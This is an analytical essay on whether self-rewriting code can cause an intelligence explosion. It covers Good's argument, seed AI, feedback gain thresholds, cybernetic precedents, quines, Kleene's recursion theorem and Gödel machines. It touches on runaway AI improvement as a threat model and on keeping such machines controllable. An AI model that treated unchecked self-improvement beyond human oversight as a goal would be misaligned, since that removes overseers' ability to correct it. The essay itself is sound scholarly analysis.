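# Recursive self-improvement as a threshold: can code that rewrites its own code produce an intelligence explosion?

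## The argument and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, either itself or its successors, including their ability to make further improvements. Its narrowest form is the self-rewriting program, which reads and changes its own code. According to a well-known claim, a program that can rewrite itself well enough crosses a threshold, after which it improves without human programmers, each improvement helps it make the next, and its abilities rise explosively. This outcome is usually called an intelligence explosion.

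The claim draws on two ideas that have different requirements. The older one concerns machines that design machines. The newer one is a proposal for a program that starts out weak and improves by editing its own code.

### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who expected in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that ultraintelligent machines would design all the machines that came after the first of their kind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes and unpacks his reasoning. A machine is ultraintelligent if it far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person and can design a machine that beats the best one people could design. Since people designed the ultraintelligent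 machine, it can design one better than itself. The new machine is a better designer again and can do the same. If each machine does what it is capable of, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows, though Chalmers allows that a disaster or disinclination might prevent this. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought people would need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to control it. Chalmers's quotation omits this proviso, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes it.

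Good had been making this argument since at least 1959, the date of a version quoted by Muehlhauser (2012). In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a procedure that starts with building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Its builders would spend many times as much to reach the latent intelligence of a baby, and a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. A note to that essay explains "explosive" as far faster than anything that had yet happened in any science, which does not imply infinite growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term much more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

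The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Each machine could design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion, or even much overall improvement. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine improves on its maker, as Good's steps require, but the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

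The outcome depends on the strength of the feedback loop. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input; negative feedback damps a change and positive feedback enlarges it. The gain of the loop is the size of a change after one trip round, divided by its size before. In the series above, each improvement comes back half as large, so the gain is 0.5. With a gain of 1, every round adds the same 10 per cent, and ten rounds multiply the machine's ability by 2.6. With a gain of 1.2, the improvements are 10, 12, 14.4 per cent and so on, and ten rounds multiply its ability by about 9.5.

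Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms but has a constant percentage rate, which is often too slow for the role that proponents of an intelligence explosion give it. For example, something that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow about a thousandfold.

Chalmers fills the gap in Good's argument with an extra assumption, the proportionality thesis. As Yampolskiy restates it in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the thesis holds that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design future AIs. On the percentage scale, the gain is 1 for as long as the thesis holds. But it may not hold. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good on this point, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to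 find or if something the research needs runs short.

### Seed AI

Good's machine starts out above human level, so people must first build a machine that capable by other means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed starting below human level. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes a program of minimal intelligence that repeatedly rewrites its own source code, without human intervention, until it reasons at least as well as a person.

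The seed AI argument depends far more on self-rewriting than Good's did. Good's argument started with a machine that was already a brilliant designer, and it hardly mattered whether that machine edited its own code or designed a new one. A seed AI starts as a poor programmer and has to improve by editing its own code.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes recursive self-improvement more cautiously than the forum's definition does, warning that it is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In this account, human programmers dominate the early stages. The program improves a few of its components, which makes it slightly better at improving components, and this may lead to a second round of changes but not a third. A program that starts without significant intelligence stays at the level of an optimising compiler, which makes code run faster without changing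 its design.

Human culture has grown at an accelerating pace because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but their brains have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, which he considered new, the system making the improvements also gets better.

### Six premises

To get from a program that edits itself to one that explodes in ability on its own, the argument needs all of the following.

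1. The program can change itself. It has a description of itself, can alter the description, and can build a working program from the result.
2. It can tell better from worse. Some evaluator (a proof, a test suite, a benchmark or a person) decides correctly whether a rewrite counts as an improvement.
3. Each improvement yields a larger one. The gain of the loop is above 1.
4. Rounds are short. The generation time, from a better system to the still better system it helps to build, is small enough for the growth to look explosive on a human calendar.
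5. No outside input runs short, whether computing power, data or anything else the loop consumes and does not itself produce.
6. People are not needed.

Showing that a program rewrites its own code establishes only the argument's first premise. Some computer viruses constantly rewrite their own code, but Yampolskiy explains that they do this to escape detection and that their underlying algorithm stays the same.

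A program's skill at rewriting code does not guarantee the remaining premises either. Judging a rewrite is hard for any general-purpose program because, as Yampolskiy notes, an improvement in one area may come with a decline in another. The size of the next improvement depends on what improvements are left to find, and that depends at least as much on the problem as on the program. Generation time depends on how long it takes to build and test a new version. Supplies of chips and data depend on the world outside the program. A program may also have full permission to edit its own files while a person decides which edits are worth trying and whether they worked.

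Premises 3 and 4 can partly substitute for each other. A loop with a gain of exactly 1 that adds 10 per cent a week multiplies ability more than a hundredfold in a year, which would surely have been enough for Good in 1962. Chalmers therefore separates an intelligence explosion, in which each generation is more intelligent than the last, from a "speed explosion", in which each generation only works faster, and treats the two as logically independent.

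Sceptics attack different premises. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that artificial agents may come close to human intelligence, but objects to the claims about growth. Thorstad argues that advocates must show both that growth will accelerate and that it will keep accelerating while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude.

### Three thresholds

Alan Turing and John von Neumann had already written about machines in terms of a critical mass or size. There are at least three thresholds, although people still speak of a single one, and a system can pass any of them without passing the other two.

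The self-rewriting threshold is the point at which a system can describe, change and rebuild itself without the result getting worse. Yampolskiy considers a program that optimises other programs for speed and is given its own source code. He supposes that the first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second 3 per cent, and that after a few more passes it would stop changing. The program would have rebuilt itself safely several times. But its gain between the first two passes, the second improvement divided by the first, would be 0.15, and once it stopped changing it would not improve again unless a programmer supplied a new idea.

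The gain threshold is the point at which each improvement leads to a further improvement larger than itself. A development loop can pass it without code that rewrites itself. Suppose a firm's engineers use a coding assistant to help build its next version. The assistant has no access to its own code, and the engineers make every change by hand. If a version that is 10 per cent better lets them build one that is 12 per cent better still, and that one lets them add another 14.4 per cent, the loop has passed the gain threshold, although progress would stop without the engineers.

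The independence threshold is the point at which improvement continues without human programmers. For example, a search program could adjust the settings of a separate speech recogniser and keep whatever lowers the error rate. It may go on finding improvements for months without human help, each smaller than the last, but the search program itself never changes. Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky calls this kind of arrangement non-recursive optimisation.

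Independence also comes in degrees, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes a scale for it from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", AIs can only just keep a field going without people. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. The independence threshold corresponds to adequacy, so a laboratory could cross it and still do much better with its staff than without them.

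Because gain and independence are separate, Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising even though the number of people, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. The number of people does not have to be zero. They criticize some writers for treating full automation of AI research as enough to produce such acceleration, since it is not enough if the gain is too low.

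### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, identifies three current senses of "recursive self-improvement". Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk and LessWrong, among others, use the phrase for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for fully autonomous improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. The first sense requires no threshold, Lambert's requires the gain threshold, and Favaro and Clark's requires independence. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

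Older definitions have problems too. Yampolskiy defines a truly recursive system as one that gets better at getting better, escapes diminishing returns, and makes more substantial improvements over time. This builds a gain above 1 into the definition, so it is almost a tautology that recursive self-improvement accelerates, and the dispute becomes whether any such system can exist. The Alignment Forum entry on the subject requires only that a system improve its own ability to make self-improvements, but concludes from this that each step will yield exponentially more than the one before. This does not follow, because the steps can shrink even when every machine is a better designer than its predecessor, as in the series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent.

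### What there is to rewrite

In 2002, "its own source code" was a natural description of the "self" in self-improvement. It fits a present-day AI system less well, because very little of what a language model can do is written as code. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. Programmers don't write the weights, and a model cannot read through and correct them as it might correct a program.

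The scaffold is the part of an AI agent that most resembles traditional source code. It is the ordinary code around a language model (prompts, tools, memory, control flow) that turns the model into an agent. A model can read and edit its scaffold like any other program, and the change takes effect at the next run, but the weights stay the same. To change the weights, a system would normally alter the training data or the training code, which determines how data turns into weights. A person or an AI system then has to run the training again, which takes computing power and time. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, count AI that creates or selects better training data for the next generation of models as a form of recursive improvement, and think it plausibly happens already. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* also includes improvements to hardware, and suggests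 that returns diminish at each level, although improvements at different levels may multiply one another.

Much of the work on training code aims to improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given level of AI performance with less computing power. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Genewein and colleagues compare the effect to having more chips. The loop can therefore run without any program literally editing itself. AI systems find more efficient methods, which allow the same chips to support more or better AI systems, and those systems look for further methods.

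The "self" in recursive self-improvement is hard to locate. Yampolskiy pointed out in 2015 that if each generation replaces most of the code of the last, it is unclear what is improving. He suggested giving up on sameness and saying that the system tries to create a different system, better at achieving the same goals. When one model helps write the training code for the next, the laboratory persists from round to round, with its chips, accumulated code, staff and models. Clark, whom Cunningham quotes, accordingly distinguishes a "prosaic" version of recursive self-improvement, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories, from a "maximalist" version in which a system designs its successor alone. Yampolskiy was reluctant to speak of self-improvement where people and programs build AI together, since the scientists themselves do not change. This objection is weaker on Clark's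 prosaic reading, because the laboratory improves as a whole and the scientists are part of it.

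## Thresholds in cybernetics: critical mass, critical size and positive feedback

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, took shape in the 1940s. Its early examples, such as the thermostat and the steam engine governor, mostly involved negative feedback, which holds a quantity steady. But several people in or near the field asked when a machine's output would start to build on itself, and they compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. In a chain reaction, a slight change in the amount or arrangement of uranium determines whether a disturbance dies away or keeps growing.

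### The arithmetic of gain

In a threshold argument, one quantity changes smoothly, and the system's behaviour changes in kind when that quantity passes a certain value. For a feedback loop, the quantity is the gain and the value is 1.

Suppose a feedback loop with a gain of 0.9 receives a push of 100. The push comes back as 90, then 81, then 72.9. After 50 rounds only about 0.5 comes back, and the total, including the original push, approaches 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 1,000. With a gain of 1.1, the same push comes back as 110, then 121, then 133.1. After 50 rounds it is about 117 times its original size, and the total grows without limit.

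Positive feedback alone is not enough for a runaway. Both loops have it, but the effect of the first levels off at ten times the push. For any constant gain g between 0 and 1, the total is the push divided by (1 − g), so a gain of 0.99 multiplies a push by 100 and a gain of 0.999 multiplies it by 1,000. A very large effect therefore does not prove that a loop has passed its threshold.

The threshold is also hard to spot early. Over 50 rounds, a push of 100 grows to a total of about 4,000 with a gain of 0.99 and about 6,600 with a gain of 1.01. Noisy measurements could easily hide that difference, but after 500 rounds the totals are about 9,900 and 1.45 million.

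### Turing's pile

Turing (1950) used the nuclear comparison in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, while answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. If she was right, a person could inject an idea into a machine, which would respond for a while and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compared the injected idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. The disturbance it causes dies away if the pile is below critical size, but in a large enough pile it will probably keep increasing until it destroys the pile.

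Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a smallish proportion were supercritical and might turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed definitely subcritical to him. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but did not claim to have shown that it could. He described this passage and the one after it as "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments.

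Turing's threshold depends on a gain, the average number of ideas that one idea provokes. This gain doesn't measure the ability to have ideas, so a supercritical mind could produce theories for a lifetime without getting better at producing them. Yudkowsky later called this weak self-improvement.

In the same essay, Turing described a loop for improving machines in which a human experimenter evaluates each one. He estimated that sixty people, working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, might take fifty years to write a program that could pass for human in conversation, if they threw nothing away. He preferred to write a simple "child" program and educate it. The experimenter would see how well one child machine learned, then try another. Turing likened the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster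 than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

### Von Neumann's critical size

In lectures from December 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines that build other machines. He started from two observations that contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and in general an automaton that builds another seems to need a complete description of it plus rules for assembling it, so the builder ought to be more complicated. Yet living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over evolutionary time they have had far more elaborate descendants.

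Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved a thing's purposive operations are. He resolved the puzzle by proposing a critical size. An automaton with too few parts can build only automata simpler than itself. Above some minimum number of parts, it can build automata at least as complex as itself, and synthesis, "if properly arranged", can then become explosive. He supported the claim by outlining an automaton that works from a coded description of itself, an idea that programmers later applied to self-describing programs.

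Von Neumann had no definition of complication and no way to measure it, and he said the whole matter would remain vague until someone defined it. As a crude substitute, he counted parts. He guessed that with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the minimum number of parts ran into the millions, but he admitted that he had no good estimate.

Unlike Turing's threshold, von Neumann's is one of size, and crossing it changes what an automaton can build. An automaton well above the critical size might build exact copies of itself forever, or build a slightly better successor only once. Von Neumann described something close to the self-rewriting threshold. His phrase "if properly arranged" includes every condition needed for the gain to also exceed 1.

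Von Neumann's model also leaves out shortages. The automaton floats among a practically unlimited supply of parts and picks up what it needs. His editor, Arthur Burks, notes that von Neumann meant to ignore fuel and energy in the first design and perhaps add a battery later. This simplification was reasonable for a question about logic, but an argument from his "explosive" synthesis to a real-world explosion has to account for the supply of parts and energy.

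In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply von Neumann's threshold to current AI through what they call a structural analogy. They have no single number for the complexity of a language model, so they replace the critical size with the condition that the system must be able to form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever part of it is being improved. They find that current models monitor themselves to some extent, but see no evidence that the models have complete access to their own workings. They judge that the models have not crossed the threshold, and present this as an assessment of how the models are built, which the paper's theorems alone do not establish. The condition is plausible for a model that improves itself unaided, but it matters less for a laboratory, where engineers and models can find a better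 training method by experiment without a full description of the weights.

### Ashby's amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby took a different approach to Lovelace's objection. In a 1952 paper, he asked whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer and answered that it could, provided the designer built it to use information from its own experience. The final design would then come partly from the designer and partly from the environment.

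In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) went on to ask how large the surplus could be. He treated intelligence as appropriate selection. In his view, new ideas are easy to generate, since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can produce them endlessly, but the ability to reject the bad ones is rare. A machine that surpasses its designer must therefore select more than its designer did.

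Ashby compared the impression that this is impossible to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could give out more work than a man put in. A stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running because his small effort releases a much larger supply of power. In the same way, a small selection can direct a larger one. Ashby imagined choosing between the only two plumbers he knew, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among about 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

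Ashby had already built a small example, the homeostat. It was a device of four interacting boxes that changed its own internal settings whenever any of four needles left the centre, and kept changing them until all four came back. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers without knowing which would work, and the machine found one that did.

Time limits what such a device can do. Ashby estimated that choosing the best two moves for each side in a simplified chess position, by trying every combination at a million a second, would take nearly a billion billion years. But how far an amplifier gets also depends on the structure of the problem. A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, is hopeless if the machine must test every combination. If it can settle each component separately, it needs only 100,000 tests, which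 take little more than a day at one a second.

Ashby's argument refutes the claim that a machine can never do better than the people who made it, but it does not contain a threshold, because the amplification happens in a single pass. The ratio of 15.6 to 1 compares output with input. A feedback loop would require using the amplifier to select a better amplifier, and we can't tell from the ratio how much better the second would be. The machine also needs a standard to select by. Klaus Krippendorff, in a dictionary entry on the Principia Cybernetica Web, describes Ashby's amplifier as one system that generates alternatives and another that selects among them by a criterion specified from outside.

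### Does any machine organise itself?

Ashby (1962) later raised a more basic difficulty in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, where he set out to refute the idea that a machine or organism can change its own organisation by itself. An entry in an online notebook, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, gives the argument. By a system's organisation, Ashby meant the rule that turns its present state into its next state. If the rule seems to change as the state changes, the observer has misdescribed it, because a single fixed rule includes all those changes. If the rule does change in response to an input from outside, the system has not organised itself. And if the observer counts the source of the input as part of the system, the enlarged system again has one fixed rule.

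*More on self-organisation varieties* (Berrisford, 2017) quotes Ashby's conclusion: "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." A machine can only appear to organise itself, and does so when it is coupled to a second machine that changes it. In the homeostat, for example, one level holds the current settings and another resets them at random.

The same argument can be made about a self-rewriting program. The code in the computer's memory changes as the program runs, but the processor follows the same rules throughout. If "the program" means the code alone, then something outside the program changed it, and if it means the code and processor together, the rule governing the whole never changed.

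Ashby's argument is correct, but it puts no ceiling on how capable a program can become. Turing had dealt with a version of it twelve years earlier, when he asked how a learning machine's rules could change if its rules of operation describe everything it will ever do. He replied that the rules that change in learning are less pretentious ones with only temporary validity, and drew a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. Many new laws can be passed under a fixed constitution, and in the same way a fixed processor can run a poor program or an excellent one. Ashby's argument does show that part of the system always stays the same, and that anyone who speaks of self-improvement should be able to say which part.

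Ashby himself gave the usual reply, which is to widen the system's boundary. He wrote, in another passage that Berrisford quotes, that for a system to be self-organising, the self "must be enlarged" to include some outside agent. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* records that the definition changed as a result, and the self-organising system is now the organism together with its environment.

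The physicist Heinz von Foerster had reached a similar position in his 1960 paper *On Self-Organizing Systems and Their Environments*, reprinted in his collected essays (von Foerster, 2003). He opens with a mock proof that no self-organising systems exist, then argues that the term is meaningless unless the system is in close contact with an environment that has available energy and order, and lives off that environment. He also finds it hard to draw the boundary of a system that has no skin.

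Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, go further and call self-organisation a way of observing systems. Their example is a simulated swarm that begins scattered and motionless. As its members gather, their positions become more orderly and their velocities less so, so whether the swarm is organising or disorganising itself depends on whether the observer records positions or velocities.

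For AI, the boundary can be drawn around a model and its scaffold, where very little self-improvement is happening, or around a whole laboratory, including its engineers, which clearly uses its own products to improve its products. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but switching between them within an argument is a mistake. A writer who uses the wide boundary to show that AI improves itself cannot then use the narrow one to conclude that it does so without people, because people were part of the loop used as evidence.

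### Maruyama's loops and Land's

Magoroh Maruyama gave positive feedback a general treatment in *The Second Cybernetics* (1963). He argued that the first cybernetics had concentrated on loops that counteract deviations, and he wanted equal attention for loops that amplify them. One of his examples is a city on a uniform plain. A farmer happens to settle at one spot, others join him, someone opens a shop, and the shop draws more people. The city grows there because the loop amplifies the small initial push from the first settler, not because the spot has any special advantage.

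Maruyama also gave a rule for telling the two kinds of loop apart. Each influence is drawn as an arrow, marked plus if an increase in one thing increases the next, or minus if it decreases it. A loop amplifies deviations if it has an even number of minus signs and counteracts them if it has an odd number. For example, more people in a city produce more rubbish, which leads to more bacteria, more disease and then fewer people. This loop has one minus sign, so it holds the population down. A larger and more modern city also has better sanitation, which reduces bacteria and therefore disease. This second loop has two minus signs, so it pushes the population up.

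The rule is easy to apply to AI. Better models help researchers find better methods, which produce better models, so every sign in the loop is a plus. But the rule uses only the direction of each effect and not its size, so loops with gains of 0.9 and 1.1 look the same in Maruyama's diagrams. Many informal arguments for an intelligence explosion correctly identify a positive loop but don't estimate its gain.

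The British philosopher Nick Land built a theory of history on the same distinction. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land says that negative feedback keeps a system in place and positive feedback carries it away. On his account, commerce and industry stimulate each other in a runaway loop that drives the modern world. Profit pays for technology, which produces more profit, and attempts to regulate the process act as negative feedback. An earlier essay, *Machinic Desire* (1993), describes the history of capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself from human resources.

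Unlike the story of a lone program that edits its own code, Land's version includes chip factories, investors, customers and engineers, so he can explain where the energy and new ideas come from, and Ashby's objection barely applies. A loop that wide may also be closer to how AI development actually proceeds, with revenue from one generation of models paying for the next. But it leaves almost nothing outside the loop to hold constant while measuring its effect. Land infers runaway growth from positive feedback, which requires a gain of at least 1, and he does not establish that. His loop also does not show that programmers become unnecessary, since people are involved throughout, even if none of them controls the whole.

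### The first nuclear pile

Yudkowsky returned to the atomic pile, this time with figures, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought a stack of uranium and graphite to the point where its chain reaction sustained itself. The pile's gain, which physicists write as k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Fermi let k reach about 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled roughly every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

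At a gain of 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double, so a doubling time of two minutes means each generation lasts about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear at once when a nucleus splits, and in a graphite pile they live for about a thousandth of a second before causing the next fission. Slightly less than one per cent emerge later, often after several seconds, from the decay of fission products. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time about a hundredfold. If all the neutrons had been prompt, the same gain would have doubled the reaction about once a second. If the gain had been about one per cent higher, the prompt neutrons could have sustained the growth without waiting for the delayed ones.

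Yudkowsky draws two lessons from the nuclear pile. The first is that steady, unremarkable progress in AI could lead to a sudden change in what AI systems do. A pile with a gain of 0.9994 cannot sustain a chain reaction, but one with a gain of 1.0006 will kill everyone in the room if nobody stops it. The second is that the pace of research is a poor guide to the pace of the thing researched. Physicists needed years to build a working pile, but events inside it happened on the timescale of nuclear reactions.

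Both lessons are sound as possibilities. Whether they apply depends on how far AI research resembles a pile, and the resemblance is uneven.

The gain of a pile is measurable because neutrons can be counted, but AI research has no obvious equivalent unit. Suppose a model's error rate on some test falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent, and then to 1 per cent. In percentage points, the second improvement is half the size of the first, a gain of 0.5, but if we count halvings, the two are equal and the gain is 1. The choice of scale decides which side of the threshold the loop seems to be on. Von Neumann had the same trouble measuring complication. The closest equivalent to a neutron count is algorithmic efficiency, because computing power has a unit and a doubling of efficiency means the same thing each time. Later estimates of the gain condition for AI research mostly rely on this measure, but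 efficiency at reaching a known level of performance is only part of what people mean by capability.

Neutrons are also identical, so one from the thousandth generation splits a nucleus just as well as one from the first. AI models are partly similar, because a laboratory can run many identical copies of a model and count them as it would count workers. But a thousand copies may all find the same idea, and finding it again adds nothing. The next idea may be harder or easier to find, and no law determines by how much.

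Fermi knew how much uranium he had, and the pile used up a negligible amount of it. AI research also depends on things that can be counted, such as chips, electricity and data, though these are often in short supply. But it also uses up a stock of undiscovered improvements whose size nobody knows. If the easy improvements are found first, the gain falls over time. For example, if the gain starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.01 each round, a push of 100 grows to about 170 after ten rounds, then shrinks, and is back below 100 after twenty-one. With a steady gain of 1.1, it would have reached 740 by then. The loop in this example passed the gain threshold but produced a burst of progress rather than an explosion.

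The pile therefore shows that a system can have a threshold of this kind, and that a very small change can carry the system across it. It provides no evidence that AI research has such a threshold, or that the threshold lies at human-level programming, at the ability to edit source code, or at any other particular point. Fermi's team could locate the pile's threshold without arguing from analogy, because they measured the neutrons at each stage as the pile grew. Below the threshold, the count rises in proportion to 1 ÷ (1 − k), so its inverse falls towards zero as k approaches 1. The team plotted the inverse and extended the line to predict roughly which layer would make the pile critical, before they laid the last bricks.

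## How a program can rewrite itself and prove the result better

Von Neumann's automaton needed a description of itself before it could build anything as complex as itself. A computer program can produce a description of itself in two lines of code. It is much harder to tell whether a rewrite is an improvement, and logicians have proved that no method can do this in every case.

### A program that prints its own code

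A program can print its own code, although it cannot hold a complete copy of that code inside quotation marks. The command `print('hello')` prints only the word hello. To print the entire command this way, the quotation marks would have to enclose the command's full text, including the quotation marks and everything inside them, and so on without end. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, because the part would be shorter than the whole.

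Programs called quines avoid this regress by storing a template and using it twice. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name s. The template has one gap, marked by `%r`, which means "insert something here, in quotation marks". It also uses `\n` for a line break and `%%` for a single per cent sign. The second line fills the gap in s with s itself and prints the result. The output is the program's own two lines, first `s =` followed by the template in quotation marks, then `print(s % s)`.

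Zhang and colleagues match the parts of a quine to the parts of von Neumann's automaton. The automaton has a constructor that builds whatever a coded tape describes, a copier that duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and a controller. Its own tape describes all three. The controller makes the copier duplicate the tape, makes the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. The automaton uses the tape once as instructions and once as text to copy, and the quine does the same with s. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, so there is no infinite regress.

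One more line turns the quine into a self-rewriting program:

```python
n = 1
s = 'n = %d\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (n + 1, s))'
print(s % (n + 1, s))
```

This program prints its own code with n = 1 changed to n = 2. The new program prints a version with n = 3, and so on forever. A three-line program can therefore pass the self-rewriting threshold, even though no version is better than the one before.

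The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can apply any computable change to its own code. Write A ≃ B when programs A and B behave alike, giving the same output for every input. According to Kleene's second recursion theorem, for every computable procedure f that turns any program into another program, there is a program e such that

e ≃ f(e).

In words, whatever procedure one chooses for altering programs, some program behaves exactly as its altered version does.

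To prove this, for any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text and then runs the resulting program. Let v be a program that turns any text x into f(d(x)), and let e = d(v). By the definition of d, e runs v on v's own text, which produces f(d(v)), and then runs f(d(v)). Since d(v) is e, this means e runs f(e).

If f turns any program x into the program "print x", then by the theorem some program e behaves like "print e", so e is a quine. If f instead turns x into "print g(x)", where g is any mechanical way of editing a text, then some program prints an edited version of itself.

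A program's access to its own code is therefore not evidence of intelligence. On an ordinary computer, a program does not even need the quine's trick, because it can open the file that contains it. A seed AI also needs a way to choose an edit g that makes the program better.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest possible test for a program's changes to itself, a mathematical proof. The program may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

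The initial code has two parts. A problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, good or bad. A proof searcher looks for proofs about the machine itself.

A utility function defines what counts as better. In Schmidhuber's main example, it is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime. Searching for proofs takes time that the machine could have spent earning reward, so the function accounts for that time.

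The machine also needs axioms that describe how each hardware instruction changes its memory, which events bring rewards or penalties, what its designers know about the environment, and what its initial code is. The code can include a description of itself for the same reason that a quine can print its own source code.

The proof searcher tries out programs that generate proofs, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time. Each of these programs also proposes a rewrite. The search succeeds when one of them proves a target theorem of the form

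u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(do not switch at time t),

where u is the utility function. If time t has not yet passed, the machine changes a single bit in its memory from 0 to 1, waits for t and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function, although the old utility function must rate the change as an improvement. Only a few parts that belong to the hardware, such as the clock, are out of reach.

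Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite made in this way is globally optimal. The proof relies on the fact that a machine that does not switch keeps searching for better rewrites. Suppose the machine considers a rewrite that would bring a reward of 110 but would delete the proof searcher. If the searcher, left alone, would soon find a rewrite worth 130, then not switching is worth nearly 130. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, and a machine with consistent axioms will not prove it. As a result, the machine does not accept a small gain that would rule out a larger one it could expect to find later.

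A rewrite is "optimal" here only in comparison with what this particular searcher would otherwise have done, judged by these axioms and this utility function. The theorem covers only the rewrites that the machine actually makes, so it still holds if the searcher never finds a proof and the machine runs its original problem solver for its whole life.

Zhang and colleagues call designs of this kind notoriously difficult to implement, and one reason is the number of steps the search may need. If some program would find a proof, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of the steps that program would take. But the constant grows exponentially with the program's length. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 10³⁴ programs of 20 instructions. If one of them would find the proof in a thousand steps, the search could need up to roughly 10³⁷ steps, which would take more than 300 billion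 years at a billion billion steps a second. A machine could speed up its searcher along the way, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof that the change is useful.

The axioms are another difficulty. A present-day AI system would have to prove, from billions of weights and a formal description of the world, that one set of weights will earn more reward than another. Schmidhuber responds to doubts about whether such proofs can work in an uncertain world by adding the axioms of probability, which let the machine state the theorem in terms of expected reward. Someone still has to supply the facts about the world.

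Schmidhuber also argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much about it either. Yet engineers constantly adopt improvements without proof, by trying them out. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a later paper by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, replaces proofs with results on coding tasks.

### No general test for improvement

A proof searcher may run forever without finding a proof. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no program that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

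Suppose such an evaluator exists. Let the task be to print the number 1, and let the old program p print 0 instead. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that runs the evaluator on the proposal to replace p with q, then prints 0 if the evaluator accepts and 1 if it rejects. Accepting q is therefore wrong, because q is then no better than p, and rejecting q is also wrong, because q is then an improvement.

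The argument works for any measure of success that depends only on how a program behaves, as long as some program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem, published in 1953. By that theorem, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

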